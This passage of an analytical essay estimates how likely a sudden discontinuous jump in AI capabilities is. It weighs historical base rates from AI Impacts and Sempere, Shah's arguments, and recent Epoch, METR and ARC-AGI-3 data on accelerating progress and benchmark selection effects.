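His first reason is that this is a single point on the curve. If a jump were equally likely in each fifth of a field's history, a 24% chance overall would mean about 5% for each fifth, and even less for a ten-year window. At the general rate of 0.12% a year for "big" jumps, the chance in ten years is 1.2%, so 5% is about four times as high. The 5% is also close to the 5.5% that Sempere's numbers give for a decade. Sempere and Shah therefore disagree much less than 30% and 5% suggest, though Shah had a far larger jump in mind.

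Shah also notes that people have worked on AI for 60 years. He expects them to have found the easy improvements already, which leaves fewer big ones to stumble on. This is plausible, and it fits AI Impacts' finding that jumps were more common in features such as ship size than in measures closer to what people wanted. But a huge effort can still produce a jump, as the Manhattan Project did.

Shah also sees nothing that should cause a jump in AI. He thinks people could have predicted many of the jumps that came from new physics, such as nuclear weapons and spaceflight, though he admits this may be hindsight. He thinks his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another participant in the 2021 debate, is about whether anything should cause a jump in AI. As Shah understands him, Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks do, so finding it could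 be like finding new physics, but Shah is unconvinced.

Finally, the debate was about an enormous jump, as if the first weapon that could destroy a city could also destroy the Earth. Shah thinks Sempere's "big" jumps are much smaller than that. He concedes that AI may matter so much that an ordinary jump in some underlying trend would have enormous effects. He also thinks milder kinds of sudden change are more likely, such as the world economy doubling in one year before it has ever doubled in four.

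Together these reasons would take Shah's estimate far below 5% if he ignored the chance that he is wrong. Another commenter agreed that the chance of a jump at a specific moment should be much lower than the chance of one at any point in a technology's history, but said the estimate could be raised again if there are good reasons to expect a jump at human level.

### Proposed causes of a jump

On an older page, AI Impacts called the base rate for all technologies "extremely low" and reviewed eleven reasons to think AI was more likely to jump than other technologies. The group found none of them convincing, though it considers the question open.

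One argument for a sudden jump in AI is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so that researchers will find most of it at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are still rare. Another argument is that human brains are not very different from those of other apes, but humans are vastly more successful, so a small improvement in AI might also have huge effects. AI Impacts answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans are now good at, such as physics, and that much of the human advantage may come from language and shared knowledge.

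A third argument is about thresholds, where a small technical improvement makes a technology much more useful. If a gun were a hundred times more useful with bullets travelling at just over 500 metres a second than at just under, manufacturers who knew this would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of bullets might then jump, while the value buyers get for their money would hardly change. AI Impacts notes that nuclear weapons, which didn't clearly jump in power per dollar, fit this pattern.

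The group also considered whether copying matters, since running many copies of one human-level AI might look like a sudden jump in the world's total intelligence. Any software can be copied this way, though. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each of them it replaces a slightly worse one. On this view, copying can make an existing jump matter more, but it can't create one.

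Some of these replies depend on the base rate. One reply is that the argument from a simple algorithm is weak because jumps are extremely rare, so simple inventions can't produce them often. That reply is much weaker if 10% or 24% of technologies jump. The page was also written before AI Impacts did most of its own count of jumps.

### GPT-3: technology or spending

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest earlier language model, from Microsoft, had 17 billion, and GPT-2, from the year before, had 1.5 billion. Sempere was surprised that OpenAI had spent so much and built such a large model so soon.

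One commenter on his survey called GPT-3 an almost central example of continuous progress. OpenAI had noticed that language models improve predictably as they get larger, and it built a larger one to see whether the pattern would hold. It did, at least for perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. Someone else objected that continuity depends on how far and how soon GPT-3 lowered the best perplexity, not on what the researchers expected.

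The objection is right under AI Impacts' definition, which ignores whether anyone predicted an advance. But even GPT-3's size was not far ahead of the trend. Parameter counts had grown about elevenfold in the year before Microsoft's model, and GPT-3 came four months after that model and was ten times larger. At the earlier pace, a tenfold increase would have taken just under a year, so GPT-3 came seven or eight months early. Sempere himself pointed to charts suggesting no discontinuity in how well GPT-3 predicted text.

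The first commenter argued more broadly that if more money buys predictable progress, any jump comes from spending, and one can check whether spending is likely to jump. As an extreme case, he considered a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that had been running for five years. He estimated its cost at about $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Spending would be 10,000 times higher, but computing for AI was growing so fast that this equaled slightly less than four years of progress, too small a jump for AI Impacts to have recorded.

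Another participant replied that sudden investment caused several of the jumps AI Impacts found, so one can't exclude such jumps when estimating the chance of one in AI while keeping them in the base rate. The first commenter agreed that they count, but he thought a jump was less likely in AI than in other technologies because he was confident that spending on AI wouldn't jump.

The same participant also thought the discussion had made jumps sound too hard to achieve. In his view, a jump in reasoning, common sense, writing code or any other strategically important ability would matter just as much as one in perplexity. He doubted that GPT-3 had made such a jump, but a future model is more likely to make one if any of these abilities counts. Including so many abilities also makes the question vaguer. The AI Impacts researcher who commented on the survey wasn't worried about a sudden advance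 in diagnosing cancer, for example, but would be more concerned about one in predicting geopolitics.

### Chess and image recognition

The measured history of AI before GPT-3 contains no large jumps, but it is short. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. At the general rate of 0.1% a year, a 34-year trend would have about a 3% chance of containing a large and robust jump, so we learn very little from its absence.

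The group also examined AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and led many researchers to switch to neural networks. It was not ten years ahead of the earlier trend in the share of images it labelled wrongly, or in two other versions of that measure, but the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. The case mainly shows that a system can change the direction of a field without being that far ahead.

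### What a ten-year jump would require now

There is better data on AI today, and the best single measure is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. The research group Epoch AI produces the index. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

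For a model released very soon after the previous record, a ten-year jump by AI Impacts' formula would need:

gain = 10 years × 15 points a year = 150 points

GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 in the same analysis, and Epoch AI has scored GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167, about 41 points higher. If OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the day after GPT-4, it would have been 2.7 years early at a past rate of 15 points a year, or about five years early at the pre-2024 rate of about 8 points a year. AI Impacts wouldn't have recorded a discontinuity in either case.

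Newer figures give the same result. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the top scorer in November 2026, at 174. It lists GPT-4 at 122; scores can change because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests. The rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 is 52 points, which would take about three and a half years at 15 points a year.

Two other measures have the same problem. The organisation METR estimates how long a task can be, in the time a skilled human would need, before an AI system fails at it more than half the time. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore an unfamiliar environment and solve problems in it. The rise so far and the gain needed for a ten-year jump are as follows:

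| Measure | Recent pace | Rise so far | Rise in years, at that pace | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 15 points a year | 41 points, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 2.7 | 150 points |
| METR's task length | Doubles every 129 days | 2 seconds to about 17 hours, 2019 to April 2026 | 5.3 | 330 million times longer |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 90 percentage points a year, March to July 2026 | 0.5% to 62.7%, March to September 2026 | 0.7 | 900 percentage points |

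Some numbers in the last column are absurd. A model ten years ahead on METR's measure would complete tasks that take a person almost three million working years. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable, so it could not measure anything close to this. On ARC-AGI-3, a ten-year jump is impossible because no model can score more than 100%.

The ten-year threshold makes sense for ships and bridges, where ten years of progress was often a modest improvement. In AI, a jump equal to only two or three years of progress could take a model from failing at a dangerous task to doing it reliably, and give its developer a large lead. The historical rates exclude jumps this small, so a low rate of ten-year jumps is not a reason to expect AI progress to be smooth in the ways that matter to people who have to react to it.

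### A steeper slope

The clearest change in the index is that it began to rise faster. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. But this analysis couldn't have detected a jump, because it required the trend lines before and after the change to meet.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to September 2026, allows both a step and a change in slope. It fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to the record-setting models that don't. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the new line was at 137.3 and the old one at 132.6. This step of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year. The slope also rose to 14 points a year. Over two years, the steeper slope added roughly 16 points more than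 the old rate would have, which is more than three times the size of the step.

One of those models, OpenAI's o1 of December 2024, was 8.4 points above the old line, or about 1.3 years early. No record-setting reasoning model up to June 2026 was more than six weeks ahead of the new line, partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models. Claude Fable 5.2 may be a larger exception, because its score of 174 is about six points, or five months, above the new line extended to November 2026, and close to the top of Epoch AI's 90% range. But the recalculated index uses a slightly different scale, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

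Reasoning models may explain only part of the faster slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speed-up in three of four measures and links it to reasoning models. However, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that the faster trend in METR's data seems to begin in February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model. The date of the change is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for the change in its index runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break.

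METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the index had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15. The rate increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. This differs from GPT-3, where most of the surprise was about spending.

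The estimate has important limits. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Globaia reports that adding other companies' models lowers the increase to 1.4-fold.

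Whether the data show a jump or a lasting acceleration depends partly on which models one includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an unchanged rate otherwise. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely.

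A company that gains 29 points a year instead of 15 is a little less than one year ahead of the old trend after a year. It would take more than ten years to get ten years ahead, and no single model would be responsible. AI Impacts would also have started a new trend long before then.

The same applies to much faster growth. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project's model predicts that if each AI improvement speeds up the next, 2027 will bring as much progress as four to five years at the old pace. AI would then end the year three to four years ahead of the trend, with the gains spread over several releases. AI Impacts notes on its AGI page that such a feedback loop wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity but could look much like one to people living through it. It doubted that the loop would be fast, because most feedback loops aren't. METR's estimate is some evidence that the loop has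 started, but a doubled pace could also be a one-time change, and there isn't yet enough data to distinguish the two.

### The benchmark that leapt

Someone who wants to show that AI progresses in jumps can find much more dramatic numbers than these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where the best score was 0.5% in March 2026 and 30% in July. It also reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

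Some of the leap on ARC-AGI-3 came from the testing conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. With the standard software, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison, the model scored 62.7%, still more than double the July record. At the pace from March to July, though, that 32-point gain would have taken a little over four months. It took six weeks, so GPT-6 Astra was about three months early.

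On the broader index, the same model was only about 1.7 points above the trend, or six weeks early. Choosing ARC-AGI-3 because the model's score jumped on it is the same mistake as estimating how often jumps happen from graphs that somebody picked for looking abrupt. A model that is tested many times, like a field with many metrics, is likely to show a jump somewhere. With 50 independent tests and a 2% chance of a jump on each, the chance of at least one jump is 64%, so most new models would show one.

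The way people design tests adds to the problem. A new benchmark is useful only if current models do badly on it, so its designers look for tasks that models fail. Scores start near zero and have to rise quickly if the models improve at all, and researchers move on to something harder once the scores approach 100%.

The index has the opposite weakness. It combines so many tests that a sudden advance in one ability, even an important one, would hardly change the total. A model that suddenly became able to break into well-defended computer systems would matter even if it wrote and reasoned no better than the last one. To allow for this without repeating the selection problem, a forecaster can name a few such abilities, and a test for each, before the next model comes out.

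The threshold for a jump would also need to suit the speed of the field. For AI, one year ahead of the trend, or about 15 points on the index, is a more useful threshold than ten years. But the historical collections can't provide a base rate for jumps of that size, because AI Impacts left out jumps of less than ten years and Sempere didn't measure his in years.
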